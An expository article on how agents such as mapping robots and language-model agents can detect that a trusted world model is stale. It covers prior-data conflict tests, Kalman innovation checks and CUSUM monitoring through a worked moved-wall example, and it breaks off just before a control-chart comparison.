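# How agents can detect that a trusted world model is out of date, and what they should do then

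## What it means for a trusted world model to go stale

A world model is a description of part of the world that an agent uses to predict what it will observe and decide what to do. The agent may be a robot with a floor plan, a program with a database, or a person who remembers where the light switch is. The model is useful because the agent trusts it. A delivery robot that re-surveyed the building before every trip would have little need for a map. But the world keeps changing after the survey ends. *A systematic literature review on long-term localization and mapping for mobile robots* (Sousa, Sobreira and Moreira, 2023) observes that a robot would have to map a static scene only once, but the places where people want robots (warehouses, shopping centres, homes) are not static.

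The trusted description, whatever it is made of, is the agent's *reference model*. It comes in four main forms:

- A map or database, which sits outside the agent. Robot maps used to hold little but geometry. Many of the maps that Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues (2026), in *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments*, survey also record objects, rooms and the relations between them, so that a robot can look up which table the cup is on.
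- A learned simulator: a neural network that has learned from past experience to predict what follows from each action, and inside which the agent can try out a plan before acting.
- Stored notes, which an agent built on a language model writes during one task and retrieves during another.
- Knowledge fixed in trained weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets and ordinary use leaves alone. What a language model holds about the world in this form stops where its training data stop.

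A reference model is *stale* if it was correct when it was made and no longer matches the world. Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, which presents a module for checking an agent's notes against fresh experience, give an exact version. Each note records a situation $s$, an action $a$ and the outcome that followed. Write $Q_t(\cdot \mid s,a)$ for the probabilities of the possible outcomes at time $t$. A note from time $t_i$ has gone stale by time $t$ when

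$$Q_{t_i}(\cdot \mid s,a) \neq Q_t(\cdot \mid s,a).$$

Both sides of this inequality describe the world, at two dates. The other notes in the store do not come into it, which is why rereading them is a poor check: a stale note can agree with all the rest, since they may all date from the same vanished state of affairs. (Taken literally the definition is also very strict. A shift in some probability from 0.90 to 0.89 makes a note stale, whether or not anybody's decision depends on it.)

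### The moved wall, and three things that look like staleness

Suppose a robot's map shows a wall 10.0 m in front of its charging dock. Over the weekend, builders move the wall one metre towards the dock. The robot's range sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest thing in its path, then returns 9.0 m. The *residual*, the observed value minus the predicted one, is −1.0 m.

The map is stale, but the robot cannot tell that from the 9.0 m figure alone. *Khronos* (Schmid, Abate and colleagues, 2024), which presents a mapping system for changing scenes, lists four possible causes of a disagreement between a measurement and a map: sensor noise, an error in the robot's estimate of its own position, an object moving through the scene, and a scene that has changed over time. Any of these could have produced the 9.0 m figure.

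Sensor noise is the easiest to separate from staleness, because it usually goes away. A bad echo gives 9.0 m once, and the next readings are 10.1, 9.9 and 10.0. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off outliers from *concept drift*, the machine-learning term for change over time in the process that generates the data. Yin and Du's module marks a note as doubtful only after the same surprise has occurred several times in a row. But repetition doesn't prove that the note is stale, because a miscalibrated sensor that reads ten per cent short will keep returning 9.0 m.

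A model that was wrong from the start, perhaps because the surveyor mistyped a distance, can give the same residual today as a stale one. Only past readings can distinguish the two. Readings near 10.0 m until last Friday suggest that the wall moved, while readings that never agreed with the map suggest a mistake. The cause affects which other entries to trust. If the wall moved, other entries of the same age are suspect, but last week's are probably fine. If the surveyor was careless, all of that surveyor's entries are doubtful, however recent.

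An observation that the model never covered does not show that the model is stale. If the robot rolls through a door into an unmapped wing, a wall there contradicts nothing in its map. Yin and Du treat an experience as new exploration, not as a conflict, when the store holds no earlier record of the same action in the same situation. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes a related distinction in the drift literature between "virtual" drift, in which the inputs change, and "real" drift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. If the owner moves the robot to a different, correctly mapped floor, the change is virtual drift, because the robot gets quite new readings but nothing in its model has gone stale.

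### From a reading to a belief

The standard way for the robot to combine the map with the reading is Bayesian updating, which requires a prior and a sampling model. The *prior* is the probabilities that the agent assigns to possible states of the world before it sees the new data. Here, the prior comes from the map. The *sampling model* is the assumed rule for how a given state of the world produces observations, including noise. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the data given that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The result is the *posterior*, the agent's updated belief.

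Let the prior for the wall's distance be a bell curve centred on 10.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and let the sensor's noise have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. For bell curves the posterior mean is an average of the two values, each weighted by one over its variance. After one reading of 9.0 m it is

$$\frac{10.0/0.1^2 + 9.0/0.2^2}{1/0.1^2 + 1/0.2^2} = \frac{1000 + 225}{125} = 9.80 \text{ m},$$

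and its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{125} \approx 0.09$ m. So a reading that was off by a full metre has left the robot slightly *more* certain than it was before, and certain of a distance at which no wall has ever stood. Four such readings bring the estimate to 9.50 m, with a standard deviation of 0.07 m. There is still no wall there.

The arithmetic is right, but the prior allowed for small errors in the survey and made no real allowance for builders. The 9.0 m value lies ten standard deviations from the prior's centre. Statisticians have formal tests for such a conflict between prior and data, but the update does not include one. In the extreme case, an agent gives a state of the world a probability of exactly zero, and no reading can raise it because zero times anything is zero. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* discusses this case, in which the excluded state may be the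 true one.

### Explaining the evidence away

That calculation treated the reading as a measurement of the wall, but a more realistic model lets the robot attribute it to something else. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011; first published in 1999) describes a model that combines a bell curve around the distance to the mapped obstacle with an allowance for obstacles that are not on the map, such as people. Fox, Burgard and Thrun tuned it on eleven million pairs of expected and measured distances, and it matched real sensors well. However, the model can attribute any reading that is too short to an unmapped obstacle, so a short reading from a wall that has moved nearer looks the same as one from a person standing in the way.

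This is the central difficulty of the whole subject. The agent has to interpret new evidence with the help of the model that may be wrong, and the more it trusts the model, the more readily it blames something else. Philosophers know the general problem as the Duhem–Quine thesis: a failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false and does not show which. The psychologist Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, works it out in probabilities, using a formula from Strevens. Let $h$ be "the map is right", let $a$ be "nothing stands between the robot and the wall", and let $d$ be a reading that is too short. Suppose that $d$ rules out the combination of $h$ and $a$, and fits every other combination perfectly. Then

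$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{1 - P(a \mid h)}{1 - P(a \mid h)\,P(h)}\; P(h).$$

Suppose the corridor is clear nine times out of ten, so $P(a \mid h) = 0.9$. A robot that was 99% sure of its map before the short reading is still 91% sure afterward, and it assigns the same 91% probability to the map being right and something being in the way. A robot that was 50% sure of its map drops to 9%.

Gershman argues that keeping a trusted theory and adding an assumption to explain a conflicting observation follows directly from rational inference, not bias. It can also lead to discovery. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and posited an unseen planet, and astronomers then found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, by positing a planet called Vulcan. He died convinced that it existed, but this time the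 theory was wrong. A language model that rejects the current date because its training data end earlier does something similar.

Under the formula, repeated short readings quickly lower the robot's confidence in the map from 99% to 91%, then 50%, then 9%, if each reading has its own independent chance of being caused by a passer-by. But Fox and colleagues note that readings reflected by museum visitors are not independent of each other when the map leaves the visitors out. Someone who stops to chat for a minute can cause hundreds of short readings, and a robot that counted each as new evidence would reject a good map. If the robot instead allows for obstacles that stay put, hundreds of readings from the same minute provide little more evidence than one. An agent's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how long it assumes the other possible causes of its readings last.

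Fox and colleagues also measured what happens when an agent relies too heavily on its current belief. Their experiment concerned a robot's belief about its position, not its map, but the mechanism is the same. Rhino, a tour guide in a museum in Bonn, worked in crowds that at times spoiled more than half of its readings. An "entropy filter" kept only the readings that confirmed the robot's existing estimate of its position. On data from a busy period, this cut the share of time Rhino was lost from 26.8% to 1.1%. The experimenters then altered the recordings so that the robot jumped to a different pose without warning. On the quieter recording, the robot took an average of 237 seconds to recover without any filter and 1,779 seconds with the entropy filter.

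A second filter, which dropped only readings that were almost certainly too short to come from the mapped obstacle, recovered in 188 seconds and also coped with the crowds. It seems to be the right choice for finding one's position, but it is close to the worst for detecting the moved wall, because a wall that has come a metre nearer produces exactly the readings this filter discards. If the builders had moved the wall back instead, the filter would have kept the readings that showed the change.

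The model can also affect which evidence the agent gets. In one of Yin and Du's tests, an agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and the layout changes twice. After the first change, the agent noted that stepping down led into a hole. The second change made that step safe. An agent that always overwrote old notes with the latest outcome would have corrected the note by stepping down once, but it never did so in 381 moves, and it failed all twenty attempts.

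### False alarms and missed changes

An agent that checks for staleness can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a report of change when nothing relevant has changed, and a *missed change* is a relevant change that the agent fails to detect, so it keeps the old model. With the same evidence, an agent can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common.

The wall example shows why. Suppose for simplicity that the map was exact, that the sensor's noise is 0.2 m as before, and that the robot raises an alarm whenever a single reading is more than 0.4 m off. If the wall hasn't moved, this produces a false alarm on about one reading in 22. If builders have moved it by half a metre, the robot misses the change on 31% of readings. Widening the tolerance to 0.6 m cuts false alarms to about one reading in 370, but the robot then misses the half-metre move on 69% of readings.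 Because readings from the old and new wall positions overlap, changing the tolerance reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A better sensor or more readings would shrink the overlap.

*Which Objects Stay?* (Canh, Zhang and Chong, 2026) measures the same tradeoff for household objects in simulated homes. Its system, HiPer, deletes an object from the robot's map when the predicted probability that the object is still in place falls below a threshold. The researchers call it premature pruning when the system deletes an object that is still there, and staleness when it keeps one that is gone.

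| Deletion threshold | Premature removals (false alarms) | Stale entries (missed changes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.137 |
| 0.3 | 0.081 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.085 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 0.955 | 0.000 |

The trade-off between the two errors is far from constant. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 removes most of the stale entries with almost no harm to the map, while going on to 1 removes the last few but ruins the map. Canh and colleagues chose 0.5, which gives the lowest average of the two error rates. That is reasonable if the errors are equally harmful, but often they aren't. A robot that wrongly deletes a mug from its map wastes a search, while one that keeps a wall where it used to be may plan a route through the wall's new position. Sousa and colleagues connect the choice with the stability–plasticity dilemma, an older problem about how learning systems can adapt to what is new and still preserve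 what they learned before.

### Kinds of change

How hard a change is to detect depends a good deal on how it unfolds over time. A *sudden* change, like the one the builders made, replaces one state of the world with another at a definite moment, so the residual jumps and stays at its new level.

*Gradual* change covers two patterns that the literature on drift often separates. In one, the old and new states alternate, and the new one becomes more common over time. For example, staff might fold a partition away one day in ten, then every other day, then permanently. In the other, usually called incremental, the world passes through intermediate stages, as when a partition moves a centimetre a week. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that the intermediate stages may not be statistically significant. Sensor noise of 0.2 m hides a one-centimetre shift, and an agent that adjusts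 its map each week may never detect the change.

*Recurring* change brings back a state that the agent has met before, as when the seasons repeat or a folding wall is open every Monday. An agent that deletes its old model as soon as it fails will have to relearn it when that state returns, so it would do better to keep both the old model and the new one.

*Unobserved* change can follow any of these courses, but it happens while nobody is looking. Giberna and colleagues separate motion that a robot perceives directly, such as a person walking past, from motion that it can only infer afterwards, such as a chair that turns up in a new place. Most of the changes that make a map stale are of the second kind. Until the robot returns, there is no residual, and the lack of one is not evidence about the wall. HiPer accounts for this by recording a "miss" only when the object's place was in view and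 the object was not found there, and by recording no evidence when the place was out of view.

An agent may return to a place and still miss that it has changed. *FOCUS* (2026), a system for detecting fine-grained changes, deals with changes in an object's identity or condition that barely alter the geometry, such as when a box of one product is replaced by a similar box of another. A range sensor will miss such changes. Yin and Du point out that if neither the agent's observations nor the feedback on its actions differ, no method that learns from experience can tell the changed world from the old one.

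## Testing an observation against what the model predicted

Even when a change shows up in an agent's readings, Bayesian updating gives no warning of it. The statistician Gelman gives a small example in *It's not "prior-data conflict", it's a conflict between prior model and data*. The prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The data give an estimate of 10, also with a standard deviation of 1. The posterior is then a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.7. As with the merged estimate of the wall's distance, neither the prior nor the data supports the result, yet the calculation produces it, in Gelman's words, "with no red flags".

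With a normal prior of variance $\sigma_0^2$ and normal noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior variance is $1/(1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma^2)$, which doesn't depend on the observation. The agent would therefore be equally sure of itself after a reading of 0.1 or 1,000. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (2025) notes this "prior-data conflict insensitivity" in a large class of standard models, those whose prior keeps its form after updating.

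### The number that the update discards

The information about surprise is there in Bayes' rule, but the update has no use for it. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, split the full model into one part for estimation and another for criticism. Write $\theta$ for the unknown state of the world and $y$ for the data. Then

$$p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta) = p(\theta \mid y)\,p(y), \qquad p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

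The sampling model times the prior equals the posterior times $p(y)$. The posterior is used for estimation, and $p(y)$ is the *prior predictive distribution*, the distribution of observations expected under the prior and the sampling model. Bayes' rule divides by $p(y)$ to make the posterior add up to one, and $p(y)$ is then usually ignored, even though it is low when the data are unexpected.

How low is too low depends on what other values the model could have produced, so Box's check compares them:

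$$p\text{-value} = \Pr\{\,p(Y) \le p(y_{\text{obs}})\,\}, \qquad Y \text{ drawn from the prior predictive distribution.}$$

The predictive check calculates the probability, if the model is right, of data at least as improbable as those the agent observed. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, warn that if this probability is very small, the posterior gives inferences about a model "of questionable relevance". They want an investigator to be both a model's sponsor and its critic, and to estimate only after criticism has failed to discredit the model. Box (1982), in *Ecumenism in Statistics*, grants that Bayes' rule can compare two models that somebody has written down. The predictive check needs no rival model, so an agent with an old map can discover that the map fails before it knows what has replaced the mapped scene.

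### Separating a bad prior from a bad sampling model

A small value in Box's check can come from a problem with the sampling model or with the prior. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, distinguish these two failures. The sampling model fails if the data are surprising under every state of the world that it allows. In a *prior-data conflict*, such as one caused by a stale map, some states would make the data unsurprising, but the prior gives those states little or no probability.

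Evans and Moshonov test a prior against data using only a *minimal sufficient statistic*. A summary of the data is sufficient if the remaining details carry no further information about the unknown state, and minimal if no sufficient summary is more condensed. For repeated readings with bell-curve noise of known spread, the average is such a summary. They prove that once this summary is fixed, the probabilities of the remaining details do not depend on the prior, so those details are not evidence for or against it, though they can be evidence against the sampling model.

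Suppose a map puts a wall at 10.0 m and the sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Four readings are 9.8, 9.9, 10.1 and 10.2. Their average matches the map exactly, but the readings are more spread out than they should be for a sensor this precise. The textbook chapter *Model Checking* gives a test for this, which divides the sum of the squared deviations from the average by the noise variance. If the sampling model holds, the result follows a chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a sum of squared standard normal values) with one degree of freedom fewer than there are readings. Here the result is $0.10/0.0025 = 40$ with three degrees of freedom. A result at least that large would occur by chance about once in a hundred million times. A result very close to zero is also suspicious, since a sensor with this much noise would hardly ever return 10.000 four times in a row.

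Evans and Moshonov check the sampling model first, because a conflict with the prior means little if the sampling model is wrong. Bailey and Box use the same order. An agent with a single reading can't do this, because one reading has no scatter to test the sensor model against, so the agent must assume its sensor model is right.

If the sampling model passes, the test of the prior is simple in the normal case. Let there be $n$ readings with average $\bar{s}$ and a noise variance of 1, and let the prior be normal with mean $\theta_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$. The prior predictive distribution of the average is then normal with mean $\theta_0$ and variance $\sigma_0^2 + 1/n$, and

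$$p = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{|\bar{s} - \theta_0|}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + 1/n}}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value falls below $z$. (For a noise variance of $\sigma^2$, replace $1/n$ with $\sigma^2/n$.)

The method also works for distributions that aren't bell curves. In another example, Evans and Moshonov test a prior for an unknown success rate. The prior is Beta(5,20), which has a mean of 0.2 and puts most of its weight on rates below one half. They simulated ten trials with a true rate of 0.9 and got nine successes. Ten successes is the only result less probable under the prior, so the p-value is the probability of nine or ten successes, 0.000117. Ten trials with a true rate of 0.25 gave one success, and they report a p-value of 0.74. By their formula it should be 1, because one success is the most probable result under this prior, and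 0.74 is what remains after leaving that result out. Neither value indicates a conflict with the prior.

### One reading of the wall

Let the map put the wall at 10.0 m and let the sensor return 10.3 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. Then

$$z = \frac{10.3 - 10.0}{\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2}} = \frac{0.3}{0.0707} = 4.24, \qquad p \approx 0.00002.$$

That is about as unlikely as a fair coin landing heads fifteen times in a row. The ordinary update merges the two values into an estimate of 10.15 m, which is wrong whether the wall has moved or the sensor has erred, yet the estimate's standard deviation is only 0.035 m.

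The denominator combines both spreads because part of the gap may be sensor noise and part may be survey error. The 9.0 m reading in the earlier example was ten of the prior's standard deviations from its centre, but only 4.5 combined standard deviations. The calculation should use the noise of the instrument that took the reading. Evans and Moshonov illustrate this with a measurement taken by one of two instruments, chosen at random. If the 10.3 m reading had come from a cruder sensor with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, $z$ would be 1.46 and $p$ about 0.15, which is no cause for alarm.

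The formula is in everyday use. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, describes a software package for clinical trials that uses it to check a prior, such as one for a drug's response rate, against interim results. The package reports five measures of conflict, but all five are functions of one standardised distance, as Penn points out, so they count as one piece of evidence even when they all indicate a conflict.

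### The same test in a Kalman filter

Engineers arrived at the same calculation by another route. A Kalman filter is a standard algorithm for tracking a quantity, such as a vehicle's position, with bell-curve beliefs. At each step it predicts the next measurement, compares the prediction with what arrives, and corrects its estimate. The difference between the two is the *innovation*, which is the residual under another name. Barak Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, sets out the standard test:

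$$\nu = z - H\hat{x}, \qquad S = HPH^{\top} + R, \qquad \text{NIS} = \nu^{\top} S^{-1} \nu.$$

Here $z$ is the measurement, $\hat{x}$ the predicted state, $P$ the variance of that prediction, $R$ the variance of the sensor noise, and $H$ the rule that turns a state into an expected measurement. $S$ is therefore the predicted variance of the innovation. If the filter's assumptions hold, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each measured quantity.

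For the wall, $H = 1$ and $P = R = 0.0025$, so the NIS is $0.3^2/0.005 = 18$. That is the square of 4.24, and the probability that a chi-squared value with one degree of freedom exceeds 18 is again about 0.00002. The innovation test is Evans and Moshonov's check for the normal case, with the filter's prediction as the prior.

The test needs only the measurements, whereas a similar statistic for the error in the estimate itself requires knowing the true state, as *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes. Engineers also average the NIS over many measurements, a form of repeated testing that the next section covers. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides that average by the number of measured quantities and gives the usual interpretation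 of the result. A value near one is healthy, a value below one indicates needless caution, and a value above one indicates overconfidence or a bias, such as a stale map would cause.

Many tracking systems also discard measurements whose NIS is above a threshold, a practice called *gating*. This spoils the test on the measurements that remain, as Or shows. With one measured quantity and a gate that passes 95% of good measurements, the accepted NIS values average about 0.76 instead of 1, even if the model is perfect. If an engineer concludes from the low average that the assumed noise is too high and lowers it, the gate will tighten and the filter will reject more good measurements. Or's remedy is to divide the accepted values by the known shrinkage factor.

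That remedy doesn't help when a wall has moved, because a gate discards readings that contradict the current belief, as the entropy filter on the museum robot Rhino did. If the map puts the wall at 10.0 m and it now stands at 10.3 m, a 95% gate around the mapped distance accepts only about six readings in ten thousand. An agent that gates its measurements therefore needs to run the test before gating, or at least count the readings it rejects.

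### How far beliefs moved

In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict Using Prior-to-Posterior Divergences*, Nott, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out a technical weakness in Evans and Moshonov's test. A minimal sufficient statistic is not unique. If the average of the readings is minimal sufficient, so is its cube. But stretching the scale this way changes which values have a low probability density, and so changes the p-value. A sufficiently extreme stretch can produce any p-value.

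Nott and colleagues instead measure how much the data changed the agent's beliefs. The best-known version of their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior,

$$\text{KL}(y) = \int \log\frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta)}\; p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta,$$

which is zero if the data changed nothing and grows as the posterior moves away from the prior or narrows. A large value is not alarming in itself, because an agent with a vague prior should learn a lot from good data. What matters is whether beliefs moved further than the agent had reason to expect. So the p-value is the probability that $\text{KL}(Y) \ge \text{KL}(y_{\text{obs}})$, where $Y$ again comes from the prior predictive distribution.

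If the map is right, one reading of the wall moves the robot's belief by 0.35 units on average. The 10.3 m reading moves it by 4.6. The probability of a move at least that large is 0.00002, the same as before. Nott and colleagues show that in the normal case the divergence depends on the data only through the squared distance from the prior mean, so the two tests always agree. In other models they can differ. Computing the divergence requires only the prior and the posterior, so nobody has to work out a sufficient statistic. However, the agent has to compute it for many simulated data sets, which takes a lot of computation in complex models. Nott and colleagues suggest approximations for those.

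They also work out how often the normal test detects a conflict of a given size if it raises an alarm whenever $p$ is below 0.05. By their formula, if the builders moved the wall by about 10 cm, give or take the same 5 cm of uncertainty as before, the robot detects the change from a single reading only 29% of the time. This rises to 81% at 20 cm and 99% at 30 cm.

### Vague maps, overconfident maps and harmless conflicts

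All these tests depend on the reference model's stated certainty. In the table, the 10.3 m reading and the sensor stay the same, and only the standard deviation given for the map's 10.0 m prediction changes.

| Map's standard deviation | $z$ | p-value | Merged estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 m | 6.00 | 0.000000002 | 10.000 m |
| 0.05 m | 4.24 | 0.00002 | 10.150 m |
| 0.2 m | 1.46 | 0.15 | 10.282 m |
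| 1 m | 0.30 | 0.76 | 10.299 m |

As $\sigma_0$ grows, the map becomes vaguer and the p-value tends to 1, so the test can no longer detect a conflict. Evans and Moshonov treat the impossibility of conflict as a requirement for calling a prior uninformative. This does little harm to the estimate, which follows the sensor, but the robot in the bottom row would never learn from this test that anything had changed. The test gives its strongest warning in the top row, where the robot most needs one because the reading has barely changed the estimate.

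Flat priors are not always vague in this sense. Suppose an agent gives every success rate between 0 and 1 the same prior density, plans to run 100 trials, and sees one success. The p-value is 1, as it would be for any result. If the agent had instead planned to stop at the first success, and that came on the hundredth trial, Evans and Moshonov's formula gives $p = 0.01$. The posterior is the same in both cases, but the p-value differs because it depends on what other results were possible, and therefore on the plan for collecting the data.

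More data won't let the test detect every change. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (Evans and Zheng, 2026) restates the general result that, as data accumulate, the p-value converges to the total prior probability of the states that were no more likely than the true one under the prior. If the map's standard deviation is 5 cm and the wall has moved by 5 cm, that limit is 0.32. No number of readings will make the test show a conflict, because the map's uncertainty already covers an error of that size.

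An overconfident map has the opposite problem. Suppose the map gives a standard deviation of 1 mm but is 5 mm off. If independent readings average 10.005 m, $p$ is 0.33 with a hundred readings and 0.000008 with ten thousand. The larger sample reveals a real conflict, but 5 mm makes no practical difference to a delivery robot. *Model Checking* notes that, with a large enough sample, any reasonable test of the sampling model will likewise detect deviations too small to matter.

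Evans and Moshonov therefore add a second step. After finding a conflict, they repeat the inference with an uninformative prior and check whether the answer changes by more than an amount $\delta$ that matters in the application. In the Beta(5,20) example, nine successes in ten trials give a most probable rate of 0.39 with the informative prior and 0.90 with a flat one, so the conflict matters a great deal. With 900 successes in 1,000 trials, the two estimates are 0.88 and 0.90. The conflict remains, but the prior now has little effect on the estimate. About 2,300 trials would be enough to keep the difference below 0.01 whatever the results.

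An agent can use this step to decide whether to use its new estimate of the wall, but not whether to go on trusting the rest of the map. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019) argue in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* that a conflict is worth detecting even when the data far outweigh the prior, because it may reveal a mistake in how somebody arrived at the prior. A robot can correct one map entry with a hundred good readings, but the other entries of the same age remain suspect.

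### What is in conflict with what

Gelman says that a *posterior predictive check* would flag the example with 0 and 10. This check compares the observed data with new data simulated from the updated model, not from the prior. *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (Yang, Nott and Presanis, 2025) calls it the most widely used way to assess a Bayesian model. *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) derives a formula for its p-value in the normal case, measuring misfit by the distance between the average reading and the true value. That formula gives the right-hand column.

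| Case | Prior predictive p-value | Posterior predictive p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Gelman's example, 0 against 10 | 0.0000000000015 | 0.00004 |
| Wall, one reading of 10.3 m | 0.00002 | 0.014 |
| Wall, 100 readings averaging 10.3 m | 0.000000002 | 0.45 |

Gelman is right about his own example, but the posterior check weakens as data come in. After a hundred readings, it fails to flag a wall that is 30 cm from its position on the map. Hjort and colleagues explain that the method in a sense uses the data twice, once to fit the model and again to test it. With a flat prior or plenty of data, the check's p-value approaches one half whatever the readings are.

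In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman defends the uneven behaviour of these p-values as "a feature not a bug", because the aim may be to explore how a model misfits rather than to reject it at a fixed rate. This defence is fair if one wants to know whether the *updated* model describes the data, since after a hundred readings it does. But an agent that wants to know whether its old map still holds has to test the readings against the old map. Hjort and colleagues propose a correction that amounts to simulating many data sets from the prior predictive distribution and counting how often the posterior p-value is as low as the one observed. In the normal case the corrected value is exactly the prior predictive p-value, but the correction needs two layers of simulation where no formula is available.

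Gelman has a more basic objection to the phrase "prior-data conflict" itself. He argues that the conflict is between a prior model and a data model. His example is the "Mississippi miracle", a striking rise in fourth-grade reading scores after a change of policy. The prior information is a long record of education reforms whose gains turned out to be artefacts. The scores contradict that record only if we assume that the Mississippi policy is like a random draw from those earlier reforms, and that the scores are unbiased estimates of something that would otherwise have stayed roughly level.

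Evans and Moshonov test the sampling model separately before they compare the prior with the likelihood, which is the data as seen through that model. They call a mismatch "prior-data conflict". Reimherr, Meng and Nicolae, in a paper that Gelman (2014) quotes on his blog, call it "prior-likelihood conflict", which is probably the better name.

Still, the objection matters in practice, because the separate test of the sampling model can't detect a constant error. The test measures the scatter of the readings around their own average, and a constant error shifts every reading equally without changing the scatter. A sensor that reads 0.3 m too long is therefore as likely to pass as an accurate one, and it then produces the same $z$ as a wall that has moved 0.3 m.

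The formula for $z$ also doesn't distinguish the map from the sensor. Swapping the map's value and standard deviation with the sensor's leaves the size of $z$ unchanged. Yang and colleagues make this symmetry explicit in a method that splits the information about one quantity into two independent sources and tests whether the difference between them could be zero. For the wall, the difference is 0.3 m with a standard deviation of 0.07 m, and $p$ is again 0.00002. The small p-value is therefore strong evidence that the map and the sensor, as the robot models them, are not both right. The robot needs other evidence to find out which of them failed, and Nott, Seah and colleagues hold that the right response to a conflict depends on why it occurred.

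## Adding up weak evidence over time

A single reading reveals a 10 cm move of the wall only 29% of the time, but the wall is still out of place at later readings. A robot that keeps measuring should eventually find the change, but it is hard to do this without also reporting changes that never happened.

### Why the robot can't just repeat the test

Suppose the robot tests one fresh reading per visit and raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05. If the wall hasn't moved, each visit carries a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the risk of at least one in twenty independent visits is

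$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

If an agent tests each new reading separately at the 5% level, its chance of at least one false alarm is 64% after twenty visits and over 99% after a hundred. Testing the average of all the readings so far lowers the twenty-visit figure to about 25%, because successive averages share most of their data, but the chance still rises slowly towards 100% as testing continues.

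This mistake is common in practice. Many companies use one language model, a "judge", to score another's answers. The usual way to check whether the judge has changed is to compare its scores with human ones over a rolling window and rerun a 5% test at every new score. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that this procedure raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. On streams that did contain a change, 16 of 60 detections came before it.

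One fix is to divide a fixed total false-alarm probability among the looks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tries a schedule that gives the $i$-th look a share proportional to $1/i^2$. With a total of 5%, the twentieth look requires a p-value below 0.00008, and the thousandth requires one below 0.00000003. False alarms stay rare, but the test is needlessly insensitive because the correction doesn't account for the overlap between looks. It also treats each look as a separate test, but the robot needs a way to combine evidence from several mildly surprising readings.

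### The cumulative sum

The statistician E. S. Page published such a method in 1954. Let $z_t$ be the residual at reading $t$ divided by the standard deviation of the sensor noise, with the map's figure taken as exact. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, keeps one running number:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0, \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t > h.$$

Each reading adds its residual, minus an allowance $k$, to the sum. If the wall is where the map shows it, the residuals average zero, so the allowance pulls the sum down. If the wall has moved back by more than $k$, the sum tends to climb. The floor at zero keeps the sum from becoming very negative during a long period without change, which would delay detection of a later change. A second sum, with $-z_t$ in place of $z_t$, is used to detect a wall that has moved closer.

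In this example, the sensor has noise of 0.2 m, and the builders move the wall back by the same amount, from 10.0 to 10.2 m. With the common settings $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, ten readings might go as follows.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 10.3 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| $z$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
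| $S$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The alarm comes at the tenth reading, though no single reading was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the expected value. The sum also gives a rough estimate of when the wall moved and how far. It was last at zero after the third reading, and the readings since then average 10.26 m. Both estimates are slightly wrong, since the wall moved before the first reading and only to 10.20 m. Such errors are expected because the alarm tends to come at the end of a run of readings that are high by chance.

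The allowance $k$ comes from the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how likely a reading is under a shift of $\delta$ and under no shift. For normally distributed noise, this ratio is $\delta(z - \delta/2)$, so subtracting $k = \delta/2$ from each residual $z$ gives a number proportional to the evidence for that shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, adds that this choice of $k$ gives the shortest average delay in detecting a shift of $\delta$ among all charts with the same false-alarm rate.

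A monitor that never stops needs a different measure of error from a single test, and engineers use the *average run length*, the average number of readings until an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the CUSUM with the older rule of raising an alarm whenever one reading is more than three standard deviations off:

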